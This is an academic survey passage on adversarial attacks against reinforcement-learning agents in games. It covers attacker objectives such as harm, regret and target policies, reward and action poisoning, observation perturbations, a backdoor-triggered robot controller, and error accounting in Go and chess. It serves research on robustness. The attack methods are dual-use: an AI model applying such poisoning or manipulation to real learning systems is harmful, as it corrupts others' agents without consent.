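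Now add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, a forfeit that loses to each of the other three. The equilibrium doesn't change, but anybody who forfeits against it hands over a full point. One of the algorithms that Jeary and Turrini describe keeps a running count of such gifts:

1. The count starts at 0, and the player plays an equilibrium policy.
2. After each round, the player works out what its policy would have earned on average against the move the opponent actually made, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to the count. Using the average keeps luck out of the count.
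3. If the exploitability of the best response to its current model is no greater than the count, it plays that best response. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium policy.

After one forfeit the count is 1, which equals the exploitability of "always paper", so the player can try that strategy for a round. If the opponent plays scissors, the count falls to 0 and the player returns to equilibrium play, no worse off than if it had never tried. If the opponent plays rock, the count rises to 2. In poker, where the opponent may hold cards the player hasn't seen, the player has to do the calculation assuming that the opponent played everything else as well as possible.

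This method requires an exact equilibrium policy, which nobody has for the largest forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against what the player's starting policy guarantees. The player can still exploit its opponent, but it protects only that lower guarantee, not the value of the game.

### Recent work on safe adaptation

*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a player can exploit weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk". The word "essentially" matters because rock-paper-scissors allows no exploitation at zero risk, but a small stake can be enough. Suppose the adversary sets aside one point for a whole match. In each round it plays paper with weight *w* equal to a third of what it has left, capped at 1, and then adds or subtracts its average result as above. Its expected loss never exceeds that one point, however long the match.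 Against the victim that favours rock, its stake tends to grow until it can play paper every time.

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) instead gives the player a fixed allowance. The player starts from a policy with a known guarantee, and every policy it uses, including those it tries only to learn about the opponent, must stay within the allowance of that guarantee. The allowance doesn't depend on gifts, so the possible loss can build up over many games.

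In simulated robotics nobody can compute an equilibrium, so the guarantees are weaker. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) train an agent against a model of its opponent. They penalise the model for differing greatly from a varied group of policies, which they use in place of equilibrium play. They report that the agent adapted to its opponent, and that a second opponent learning to beat it still found it hard to exploit.

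*Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, by Wu, Tang and colleagues, studies a player who has only recordings of its opponent. Its method maximises the player's worst result against *every* policy that agrees with the recordings. Like the version of restricted Nash response that sets *p* for each situation, it exploits what the player has seen and prepares for the worst everywhere else. A more obvious method is to train a copy of the opponent from the recordings and then a best response to the copy. In a simulated football task, that response soon overfitted the copy and did much worse against the real opponent.

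### Best responses that lose to weak players

The poker program A60 was a failed experiment that loses more than 2,000 millibets a hand to its best response, far more than it would lose by folding every hand. Yet it beat all six best responses that Johanson and colleagues had computed against other programs, by between 48 and 557 millibets a hand. The restricted responses to the same six programs all beat A60.

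The best responses are fragile by accident, because maximising reward against one opponent does not constrain how a player behaves in situations that opponent never creates. For example, if a poker player's opponent never raises, a plan to fold every hand to a raise loses nothing against that opponent. A best response may well include this plan, and it would then lose easily to the first opponent who does raise.

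A poor record against other players is therefore weak evidence that a policy is an attack, though it does show that the policy is specialised. This is true even of the Go adversaries that beat a superhuman program and lose to amateurs. Both responses to A60 exploit the same program, so it would be odd to call the one that wins 2,170 an attack and the one that wins 582 good play just because the second also does well against other players.

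A highly exploitable player won't necessarily lose often. Davis (2015) points out that exploitability measures only the worst case, not how likely that case is, and that it can correlate poorly with results against actual opponents. "Always paper" is as exploitable as a rock-paper-scissors policy can be, but it loses on average only against opponents who play scissors more often than rock.

### Best responses that look silly

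The victim that favours rock has a single best response, but every policy is a best response to an equilibrium player, including always playing rock or copying its last move. In the version with forfeits, the adversary only has to avoid forfeiting to play a best response to the equilibrium player.

The same thing happens in larger games. An equilibrium victim that chooses at random between several moves typically leaves its opponent with several equally good replies. In a game like Go, where only the result counts, a player who is certain to win can also waste moves without lowering its reward. Training does not favor sensible-looking policies over others that earn the same reward, so the policy it produces may depend on where it started and on chance.

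If an adversary behaves absurdly against an unexploitable victim and still earns the value of the game, it hasn't tricked the victim, because a sensible policy would have earned the same. If an adversary earns more than the value of the game, the victim has a flaw, no matter how the adversary played.

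## Choosing what the attacker wants to happen to the victim

In a zero-sum game, an adversary that earns more than the value of the game exposes a flaw in its victim. This doesn't hold in other games, where the adversary can earn a lot while the victim also does well, or can leave a victim that played perfectly with a very low payoff. An attacker in such a game has to decide what it wants before training, and different goals can lead to completely different policies.

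### Five goals

Write U<sub>ν</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) for the victim's expected discounted reward, to go with U<sub>α</sub> for the adversary's. With π<sub>ν</sub> frozen, the attacker can look for the policy π<sub>α</sub> that maximises any of these:

| Goal | What the attacker maximises |
|---|---|
| own gain | U<sub>α</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) |
| harm | −U<sub>ν</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) |
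| difference | U<sub>α</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) − U<sub>ν</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) |
| target policy | E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> · 1{victim's action at time *t* = π†(s<sub>t</sub>)} ] |
| regret | max<sub>π′</sub> U<sub>ν</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π′) − U<sub>ν</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) |

The policy π† is whatever the attacker wants the victim to do, and 1{…} equals 1 when the victim does it and 0 otherwise. *Regret* is the gap between the most that any policy could have earned against this adversary and what the victim actually earned. (Dividing that gap among the moves of a long game is a separate problem.)

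In a zero-sum game, U<sub>ν</sub> = −U<sub>α</sub> for every pair of policies, so maximizing the attacker's own gain also maximizes harm to the victim. The difference U<sub>α</sub> − U<sub>ν</sub> is then 2U<sub>α</sub>, and doubling every score doesn't change which policy scores highest, so all three goals select the same policies. The same holds if the two rewards always add up to a constant *c*, because harm is then U<sub>α</sub> − *c* and the difference is 2U<sub>α</sub> − *c*. In other games, U<sub>α</sub> may not determine U<sub>ν</sub>, so the three goals can disagree.

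Regret can disagree with them even in a zero-sum game, where it works out as

regret = [U<sub>α</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) − v<sub>α</sub>\*] + exploitability(π<sub>α</sub>)

The bracket is what the adversary earns above the value of the game. The other term is the *adversary's* exploitability, so an attacker that maximises regret benefits from leaving itself open to a reply that the victim fails to find. Against the rock-paper-scissors victim that favours rock, "always paper" earns 0.25 and has an exploitability of 1, which gives a regret of 1.25. No other policy does better, so all the goals agree there except the target policy, which is irrelevant because that victim's habits are fixed. But if two adversaries both beat a Go program every time and only one of them loses to amateurs, they score equally on own gain, while the one that loses to amateurs scores higher on regret.

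### A victim with one move

Now suppose the adversary chooses A, B or C and the frozen victim always plays X, although it could have played Y.

| Option | Attacker gets | Victim gets from X | Victim would have got from Y | Difference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −5 | −5 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

An attacker that maximises its own payoff picks A, the best response. This is hard to see as an attack, since A also gives the victim its highest payoff from playing X. An attacker that wants to do harm picks B, as does one that maximises the difference between its payoff and the victim's. The victim loses 5, but X wasn't a mistake, because Y would have lost just as much. An attacker that maximises the victim's regret picks C, because it is the only option against which X is the wrong move, even though the victim does better under C than under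 B.

An attacker could also give the victim's score a different weight, λ, by maximising U<sub>α</sub> − λU<sub>ν</sub>. It would pick A if λ is below 2/7 and B if it is above. No value of λ makes it pick C, so an attacker that only weighs the two players' scores would never find the victim's one mistake. The attacker's choice also depends on the units of the rewards. Dividing all the victim's rewards by ten changes nothing about the victim's situation, but it makes an attacker that maximises U<sub>α</sub> − U<sub>ν</sub> switch from B to A.

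### Why the robot experiments avoided driving

Although Behzadan and Munir had already pitted autonomous vehicles against an adversarial car, Gleave and colleagues left out driving because of cases like B, where the victim loses without playing badly.

Suppose two drivers meet on an unmarked road. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, each earns 1. Otherwise they crash and each loses 10. If everyone else keeps right, a driver does best by keeping right too. An attacker that keeps left will still crash into a driver who keeps right, but the attacker also loses 10.

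The policy with the best guarantee here is to toss a coin, which averages −4.5 against anybody. A driver who did this would be harder to exploit than one who keeps right, but would do much worse on ordinary roads, averaging −4.5 instead of 1. In a zero-sum game, an opponent can profit from any policy that falls short of the best guarantee. In this game the attacker doesn't profit, and a driver who keeps right is exploitable because they are cooperating with other drivers.

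Regret only partly handles this case. Keeping left would have earned the victim a reward of 1 instead of −10, so its regret is 11. That score is fair if the victim could see the other car in time, but harsh if it couldn't.

### Games with draws and bonus points

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* that many competitive games aren't strictly zero-sum. Some give both players the same reward for a draw. Others give rewards during play, such as for killing enemies or collecting resources, and an adversary can earn many of these without hurting its victim much.

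They therefore trained adversaries to maximise the difference between the two players' rewards. Unlike Gleave and colleagues' attacker, this one needs to know the victim's reward at every step. One neural network estimates the adversary's future reward and another estimates the victim's. Each update keeps the new policy close to the old one so that, in theory, the difference in rewards never shrinks.

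Guo and colleagues compared the difference attack with Gleave and colleagues' own-gain attack in four simulated robot games and in the strategy game StarCraft II. In StarCraft II, the difference attack won 98% of its games and the own-gain attack won 31%. The improvements were smaller in the robot games, which Guo and colleagues say is because the adversary's gains there were already partly the victim's losses.

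They also retrained the StarCraft II victim against each attack. After retraining against the own-gain attack, it won or tied 87% of games against that attack but only 4% against the difference attack. After retraining against the difference attack, it won or tied 89% of games against that attack and 99% against the own-gain attack.

These results don't show that training an attacker to hurt the victim is a better way to win. The own-gain attacker in StarCraft II earned rewards for things other than winning, so it may have collected a high reward while losing most of its games. Someone who only wants the attacker to win could drop the intermediate rewards, which would make the game zero-sum again, apart from draws. Guo and colleagues accept that in a strictly zero-sum game their goal amounts to maximising the adversary's own reward.

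In sumo between four-legged robots, a match counts as a draw if a robot falls without having touched its opponent. Neither attack won often, but the difference attacker learned to jump to the ground without touching its opponent, and won or tied about 88% of its matches. The own-gain attacker stayed still. Their different goals may explain this. If a draw carries the same penalty as a loss for each player, an own-gain attacker gains nothing by drawing instead of losing. A difference attacker does, because a draw makes the difference zero, while a loss makes it negative.

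The victim probably couldn't do much about an opponent that threw itself to the ground. When Guo and colleagues hid the adversary from the victim, the victim's results hardly changed. The weakness was in the rules, and Gleave and colleagues had already removed it from their version of sumo, where a robot wins if it stays standing after the other falls, whether or not they touched. They also gave the adversary a negative reward for a tie, as for a loss.

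### One bad teammate

In a fully cooperative game every player receives the same reward, so U<sub>α</sub> = U<sub>ν</sub>, and an adversary that maximises its own reward acts as a good teammate. Maximising the difference U<sub>α</sub> − U<sub>ν</sub> doesn't help the attacker either, because the difference is zero whatever it does. An attacker that wants the team to fail has to minimise U<sub>ν</sub> directly.

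In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a StarCraft II team of two Stalkers and three Zealots. They took control of one Stalker and trained it to minimise the team's total reward. This was a single-agent problem because the other four units kept following their trained policies, which didn't change. The table gives averages over 500 games for each way of choosing the Stalker's actions.

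| The captured Stalker's actions | Team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| its normal trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| whichever the team's value network rates worst | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| whichever its own network rates worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| a policy trained to minimise team reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions caused nearly all of the drop in wins, and training for harm only eliminated the last few wins. The team evidently can't win without its second Stalker. This is a serious weakness in a system, but as in B, the remaining four units may have had no way to win.

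The trained Stalker at least behaved like a saboteur. It left its team at once and hid until its teammates were nearly beaten. Then it walked towards the enemy and usually died, sometimes luring teammates along. With the cruder methods that always chose the worst-rated action, the Stalker stayed hidden and alive until the game ended.

### Rewarding an attacker for the victim's mistakes

An attacker that tries to harm its victim will create a hopeless situation whenever it can, which makes it a poor training partner. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, using an adversary that designs practice mazes for a learning agent. An adversary rewarded for the agent's failures can earn its reward by walling off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze. They instead rewarded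 the adversary for regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the agent's own. An unsolvable maze then scores zero, because the best achievable result is also a failure.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the best achievable result. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent, the *antagonist*, alongside the one they want to improve, the *protagonist*:

1. The adversary places the start, the goal and the walls.
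2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average result.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If faster solutions earn more, the adversary does best by building the *easiest* maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the mazes have to get harder.

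The estimate of regret can be too low or too high. A solvable maze scores zero if neither agent has found the way through. Luck can also raise the estimate, because it compares one agent's best attempt with the other's average. Two identical agents that each solve a maze half the time would usually produce a score of about half the reward. Dennis and colleagues nevertheless found that using the best attempt reduced noise and gave the adversary a better signal.

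The trained agents were tested on hand-designed mazes they had never seen. On one called Labyrinth, agents trained against a regret-seeking adversary succeeded in 40% of trials, and agents trained against a harm-seeking one succeeded in 10%. On another, called Maze, the rates were 18% and 0%. Agents trained on random layouts solved neither. In a separate experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the experimenters stopped limiting the adversary's strength, the harm-seeking version drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while the regret-seeking version left the task possible.

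The A/B/C example shows the same thing on a small scale if the victim can learn. A harm-seeking attacker plays B forever. The victim loses 5 whether it plays X or Y, so it has nothing to learn. A regret-seeking attacker starts with C, which teaches the victim to play Y. The attacker then does best with A, where Y earns 1 less than X. The two settle when the victim plays Y 80% of the time and X 20%, which limits the victim's expected regret to 0.8 whatever the attacker does. Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that the protagonist has minimised its worst-case regret if it is in equilibrium with an adversary and antagonist that jointly play a best response to it.

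An attacker facing a frozen victim could use this method by training another agent in the victim's place. This would take a lot of compute, because the attacker would have to find a new best response to the adversary every time the adversary changed.

### Making the victim do something in particular

Sometimes the attacker cares more about what the victim does than about how it scores. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covers both goals by giving the attacker its own reward function g(s, a, r), which depends on the state, the victim's action and the victim's reward. Setting g = −r rewards the attacker for harming the victim, and setting g = 1 whenever a = π†(s) rewards it for making the victim follow a target policy π†. The paper proves that with a fixed victim and finitely many possible rewards, the attacker can compute an optimal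 attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and of the victim's policy. Regret doesn't fit this form, because it depends on what another policy would have earned, which *s*, *a* and *r* don't include.

No adversary could make the victim in the A/B/C example play Y. An attacker who shares an environment with a frozen victim can only lead it into situations where its policy already does what the attacker wants. McMahan and colleagues' attacker is more powerful because it can directly alter the state and the victim's observations, actions and rewards.

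An attacker can go further if the victim is still learning, and teach it a new policy. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023), the attacker sits between a group of learning agents and their environment. When an agent picks any action other than the target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and tells the agent that its reward was zero. It doesn't interfere when the agent picks the target action itself. The environment therefore changes in the same way whatever an agent chooses, but only choosing the target action earns a reward, so the agents learn to choose it.

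Liu and Lai count the agents' departures from the target policy as the attacker's loss. The attacker's cost is the number of actions it replaces plus the total amount by which it changes rewards. For *m* agents, they prove that on average

loss ≤ m · R(T) / R<sub>min</sub>  and  cost ≤ 2m · R(T) / R<sub>min</sub>

where R(T) bounds how much regret each agent's learning algorithm builds up over T steps and R<sub>min</sub> is the smallest expected reward for a target action. Take two agents with a regret of 1,000 over a million steps, and an R<sub>min</sub> of 0.5. The agents depart from the target at most 4,000 times, and the attacker's cost is at most 8,000. A learning algorithm with lower regret makes both bounds *smaller*, so a better learner may be easier to control.

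An attacker that knows only its own reward function and has no target policy must first explore to find one. Liu and Lai then measure its loss as how far its reward falls short of what the best policy would earn it. For one common learning algorithm, they show that the loss and the cost grow no faster than K<sup>2/3</sup> over K games, so both still become negligible per game as K grows.

An attacker can also get the victim to adopt a target policy without tampering with anyone's rewards or actions. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker controls only the victim's partner, and changes the partner's behaviour until the target policy is the victim's best reply. In the strictest version of the attack, every deterministic policy that comes within ε of the victim's best possible reward must match the target in all the situations that arise. The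 victim then does what the attacker wants with a regret of less than ε.

Target policies have become more common in recent attacks. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, argue that an attacker who looks only at the victim's reward may miss the more precise manipulation that matters in safety-critical settings. They train an "intention policy" from human preferences about how the victim should behave, then train an adversary to make the victim follow it. Other attackers pick much simpler targets:

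- *SEBA* (2025) alters a victim's visual observations to push one component of its action into a chosen interval, and counts the attack as a success whenever the action lands there.
- *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) trains a robot's controller to respond to a hidden trigger by stopping, driving straight or turning left or right. "Left", for example, means 60% of top speed and 90% of the maximum turning rate.
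- *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) obtains its targets by training an agent in an environment with altered rewards. In one case the target is a simulated cheetah that runs backwards, and in another it is a pendulum that stays at 90 degrees.

All three tamper with the victim's observations or its training. They show what outcomes an attacker might aim for, but they are not evidence that an opponent could cause those outcomes through ordinary moves alone.

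Harming the victim is also still a standard goal. *CIVA* (2026) describes an existing attack that trains a policy to minimise the victim's total reward by altering the victim's observations, with a limit on the size of each alteration.

### Costs and detection

That limit is one way to make the attacker's goal account for the size of the attack. The attacks in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reverse the problem by requiring the target policy and minimising the change to the rewards needed to achieve it. The attacker who controls the victim's partner likewise tries to depart as little as possible from the partner's normal behaviour.

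A constraint can change which option an attacker chooses. Suppose the attacker in the A/B/C example wants to do harm, but would arouse suspicion if it earned less than 2. This rules out B. C hurts the victim more than A does, so the attacker chooses C and exposes the victim's mistake without having looked for it.

Lin and colleagues' full attack alters what the Stalker observes until the Stalker itself chooses the harmful action. Some actions are hard to induce this way because the Stalker's network rates them far below its preferred action, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty to training based on the square of that gap. With the penalty, the average alteration fell from 9.01 to 8.33 (summed over 96 features that each range from −1 to 1), but the damage didn't fall. The attack reduced the team's reward by 10.62 with the penalty and 10.54 without it. Controlling the Stalker directly reduced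 the reward only slightly more.

The risk of detection can also rule out an attack that would otherwise work. Liu and Lai show that an attacker who can set rewards to any value can always install a target policy efficiently by changing rewards alone. But a large negative reward is easy to notice in a game where rewards run from 0 to 1. If the altered rewards must stay in the normal range, there are games where changing rewards alone fails and games where replacing actions alone fails, so their attack does both.

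An adversary in a shared environment makes only legal moves, so there may be no altered data to find, but odd behaviour, such as a goalkeeper lying on the ground, can still reveal it. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the goal in the literature shifted from maximising the adversary's win rate to lowering the victim's reward, and then to limiting how strangely the adversary behaves. It criticises the win-rate goal for failing to exploit a victim's specific weaknesses. That seems too harsh for zero-sum games, where a best response already exploits the victim as much as possible.

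McMahan and colleagues account for detection by specifying which changes their attacker can make in each situation. In their example, an agent has 20 steps to cross a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for each step that it enters or stays on the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. Without an attack, it earns 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions away from the start and the goal, but the agent's usual route passes through one of them. Falsifying the agent's position there reduced its total to −100, and overriding its actions reduced it to −160. Physically moving the agent kept it from reaching the goal and left it with 0.

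The agent's best defence was a different route between the two regions, which still earned 3 against the strongest attack. To find such a defence, McMahan and colleagues assume that the victim commits to a policy and the attacker then plays a best response to it. If the attacker can falsify observations, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. If the attacker can't falsify them, the game has limited length and the victim sees its full state, the victim can find an optimal defence in polynomial time.

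The best defence also depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker only wants to harm the victim, the game between them is zero-sum and the victim should play its equilibrium policy. Against other attackers, the victim may do better by taking their goals into account. In the A/B/C example, switching from X to Y doesn't help against an attacker that wants to cause harm, because the victim loses 5 from B either way. An attacker that wants to cause regret would respond to the switch by playing A instead of C, and the victim would get 1 instead of 0.

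## What counts as a mistake in a game of many moves

The victim in the A/B/C example made only one move, so we could check whether it was a mistake by comparing two numbers in a table. A game of Go lasts around 300 moves, and the reward comes only at the end. Anyone who claims that an adversary makes its victim play badly has to identify which of those moves were bad.

### A definition made for photographs

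The usual definition of adversarial examples comes from work on image classifiers. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes them as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". In its main example, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier confidently labels it a gibbon. The noise is too slight to change what the photograph shows, so the correct label is still "panda" and any other answer is a mistake.

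Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, later explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) why researchers make such small changes. Labelling every attack image by hand would be slow and expensive, so they start from an image with a known label and assume that slightly changed versions keep that label. He would like the changes to be as large as possible without altering the right answer. His definition doesn't require an original image. He counts as an adversarial example a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag to fool a classifier, whose only label for it was "material". He also counts attempts that fail, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

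Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised the small-change rule as a model of security. They found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes to a given input. Spammers write their messages from scratch. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past an automatic filter, because viewers don't mind. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over without knowing anything about machine learning.

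Without the small-change rule, the definition fits games better, since an adversary in a game can make any legal move. Gleave and colleagues used this broader definition for their robots. But researchers had also relied on the small-change rule to know the right answer, and games have no obvious replacement for it. The adversary has no original position to stay close to, because both players create each position as they play. Nobody supplies a correct move for each position, and several moves may be equally good. Whether a move was good also depends on later play. In chess, for example, sacrificing a piece may win or lose the game depending on the follow-up.

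### Changing what the agent sees

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, avoided part of this problem by altering what an agent saw and leaving the game itself alone. They trained agents on four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders, and added a small change η to each screen image before it reached the agent:

η = ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(θ, x, y))

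Here *x* is the image, θ is the network's weights, and J measures how far the network's output is from the desired answer *y*. The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub> J shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase J, and the attacker changes every pixel by ε in that direction. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attack with ε = 0.001 often cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small vanishes when the image is stored with the usual 256 levels of brightness. Another version changed a few pixels by large amounts, and in Pong it added a fake ball below the real one.

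The formula needs a correct answer *y*, which Atari games don't provide. Huang and colleagues used the agent's preferred action instead, assuming that a well-trained agent usually picks the best one. The attack therefore pushes the agent away from its preferred action even when another would be just as good. The agent's lower score over whole games is the evidence that it made mistakes.

The method works because the attack changes the image but not the state. The ball in Pong is still where it was, so the right action is the same. But an adversary in a shared environment changes the state. If a robot goalkeeper lies down, the best kick may change, so what the kicker would have done against a standing goalkeeper is no longer a reliable standard for judging the kick.

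### Two extra stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, tried to apply the small-change rule to Go. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones in territory that one side already controlled, where the stones made no real difference to either player's chances. They then checked whether a Go program's next move became a losing one.

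In place of correct labels, they used an "examiner", which was KataGo with 800 visits a move. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. To count as a success, an attack had to meet several conditions:

- In the original position, the program chose a move that cost it at most 15 percentage points.
- In the altered position, it chose a move that cost it at least 50.
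- The original move was still good in the altered position, and the new move would have been bad in the original one.

Against KataGo with 50 visits, the attack succeeded in 68% of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. One extra stone was enough in 21% of the 19 games. Against KataGo's network without search, two extra stones worked in every game and one worked in 84%.

The networks seem to rely too much on the last move. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output for a position with its output for the same position reached by a different last move, the success rate of the one-stone attack fell from 84% to 58%.

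Lan and colleagues want to count only mistakes that a much weaker player can recognise, so what counts as a mistake depends on how strong the judge is. They exclude failures to find the brilliant moves that Go programs were already known to overlook, because an amateur would find the program's choice reasonable even after seeing the answer. Three amateur players looked at a random sample of 100 positions altered with extra stones. In 90% of them, the players quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless. They recognised every bad move by a program playing without search, but only 70% of the bad moves by programs that searched.

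Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. The network's input also includes the recent moves, which show that the victim's last move looks pointless. They add that an attacker who could force moves on the victim would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. This resembles Gilmer and colleagues' point about knocking over the stop sign. The objection also applies to the one-stone attack, because the players take turns. If one stone is added and it is the victim's turn again, the victim must have either played that stone itself or passed.

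The objection shows that no ordinary opponent could carry out this attack, but it doesn't refute the narrower finding that KataGo, with little search, can overlook moves that amateurs see. Lan and colleagues acknowledge they could find such positions but had no systematic way to steer a program into them.

### Adding up the errors

Lan and colleagues judge a move by how much it lowers the chance of winning. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, make this idea exact for chess. If both sides play perfectly from a given position, the result is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. That result is the position's minimax value, and a player errs by choosing a move that worsens it. This standard requires no original position and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Goodfellow likewise wanted to define mistakes by an absolute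 standard of correct behaviour, since people can be wrong too.

The same definition can account for a whole game. Consider a zero-sum game like Go or chess, in which the players take turns, both see the whole position and nothing depends on chance. Let v(s) be the victim's final payoff from position s if both sides play perfectly from there.

- When the victim moves, its best move keeps *v* the same, and no move can raise it. The victim's error is the amount by which *v* falls.
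- When the adversary moves, its best move also keeps *v* the same, and no move can lower it. The adversary's error is the amount by which *v* rises.

At the end of the game, *v* is simply the victim's payoff. If the positions are s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>T</sub>, then

v(s<sub>T</sub>) = v(s<sub>0</sub>) + [v(s<sub>1</sub>) − v(s<sub>0</sub>)] + … + [v(s<sub>T</sub>) − v(s<sub>T−1</sub>)]

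because all the values in between cancel. Each bracket is either an error by the adversary or minus an error by the victim, so

victim's payoff = v(s<sub>0</sub>) − victim's total error + adversary's total error

Zare (2000) uses the same equation for backgammon, with an extra term for the luck of the dice. In reinforcement learning, a similar sum proves the *performance difference lemma*, which splits the difference between two policies' total rewards into contributions from each step. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names Kakade and Langford (2002) as one of the first sources for the lemma.

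The table gives invented results for four games of Go. The payoff is the margin in points, and perfect play by both sides would end in a tie.

| Winner | Loser | Winner's errors | Loser's errors | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong opponent | the victim | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| adversary | the victim | 25 | 40 | −15 |
| strong opponent | a beginner | 1 | 41 | −40 |
| a beginner | another beginner | 25 | 40 | −15 |

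A player who loses from an even start must have made larger errors in total than the winner, however well or badly the winner played. Causing mistakes therefore isn't enough to distinguish an attack from good play. Wang and colleagues write that their adversaries win by tricking KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The adversaries' own bad play is the more informative part of this description, because KataGo would have to make errors to lose to anyone from an even start.

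The size of the loser's errors doesn't identify an attack either, since the beginner in the third game errs by 41 points against ordinary good play. The winner's errors distinguish the adversary, who gave away 25 points and still won, from the strong opponent, who gave away only 1. But the game between two beginners has exactly the same numbers as the adversary's win. To tell those two games apart, one also has to know that the victim normally makes far smaller errors.

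A sudden rise in a player's errors may have an ordinary cause, such as harder positions. Anderson and colleagues studied about 25 million chess endgame positions from human games and found that the difficulty of a position predicted errors much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. A strong opponent who steers the game into difficult positions can therefore expect more errors without doing anything that looks like an attack.

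### When both players move at once

Gleave and colleagues' robots don't take turns, and neither do players of rock-paper-scissors. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) gives a version of the lemma that covers such games. Written from the adversary's side, and without the terms that the paper adds to reward random play, it becomes

U<sub>α</sub>(π<sub>α</sub>, π<sub>ν</sub>) − v<sub>α</sub>\* = E<sub>s</sub>[g(s)] / (1 − γ)

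Here g(s) is how much higher the adversary's expected payoff is when both players use their actual policies in state *s* instead of equilibrium policies, assuming both play perfectly afterwards. The average covers the states that the players visit, and later states count for less. For "always paper" against the victim that favours rock, g(s) is always 0.25, so the total is again 25.

But the 0.25 can't be split into errors by the victim and errors by the adversary. Every move earns 0 on average against an equilibrium player, so none of the victim's individual moves is a mistake. The victim's flaw is that it plays rock too often. Losing from an even start therefore always requires mistaken moves in Go and chess, but not always in games with simultaneous moves.

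### Estimates with the same blind spot

The equation is exact for Go, but nobody can calculate the values in it. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. Computers have solved chess only for positions with a few pieces left, by working backwards from finished games. Anderson and colleagues used a table of every position with up to six pieces, and a table for seven takes more than 100 terabytes. They chose not to use a chess program's evaluations for other positions, because a program may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result.

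A program's evaluations are especially unreliable for its own play. Zare notes that the backgammon program Snowie would rate its own moves as perfect and rate other players higher for playing like it. An analyst who used a Go program to evaluate that program's loss to an adversary would have the same problem, because the evaluation could miss the blind spot the analyst wants to measure.

Suppose the adversary from the table makes all its weak moves first. The victim then ignores a threat to a large group of stones, and the adversary captures the group. The next table compares the victim's true prospects at each stage with the estimates of an evaluator that also overlooks the threat.

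| Stage of the game | True value for the victim | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| after the adversary's weak moves | +25 | +25 |
| after the victim ignores the threat | −15 | +25 |
| after the capture | −15 | −15 |

According to the evaluator, the victim made no mistakes and the adversary gained 40 points with its last move. The errors still add up to the right result: 0 − 40 + 25 = −15 with the true values, and 0 − 0 + (25 − 40) = −15 with the estimates. This happens with any evaluator that gets the final score right, because the values in between cancel, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual errors are correct.

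The 40-point gain, however, means that at least one of the two estimates was wrong, because with true values, no move can improve the position of the player who makes it. (KataGo similarly misjudged its chances of winning against one of Wang and colleagues' adversaries.) An analyst could then search the earlier positions more deeply.

Lan and colleagues had to deal with this too, because their examiner was a version of KataGo. They gave it a hint by making it also consider the best move from the original, unaltered position, and used whichever estimate was higher. This method doesn't work for a strange position that an adversary has reached through ordinary play, because there is no original position to take the hint from.

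### Moves that cost nothing

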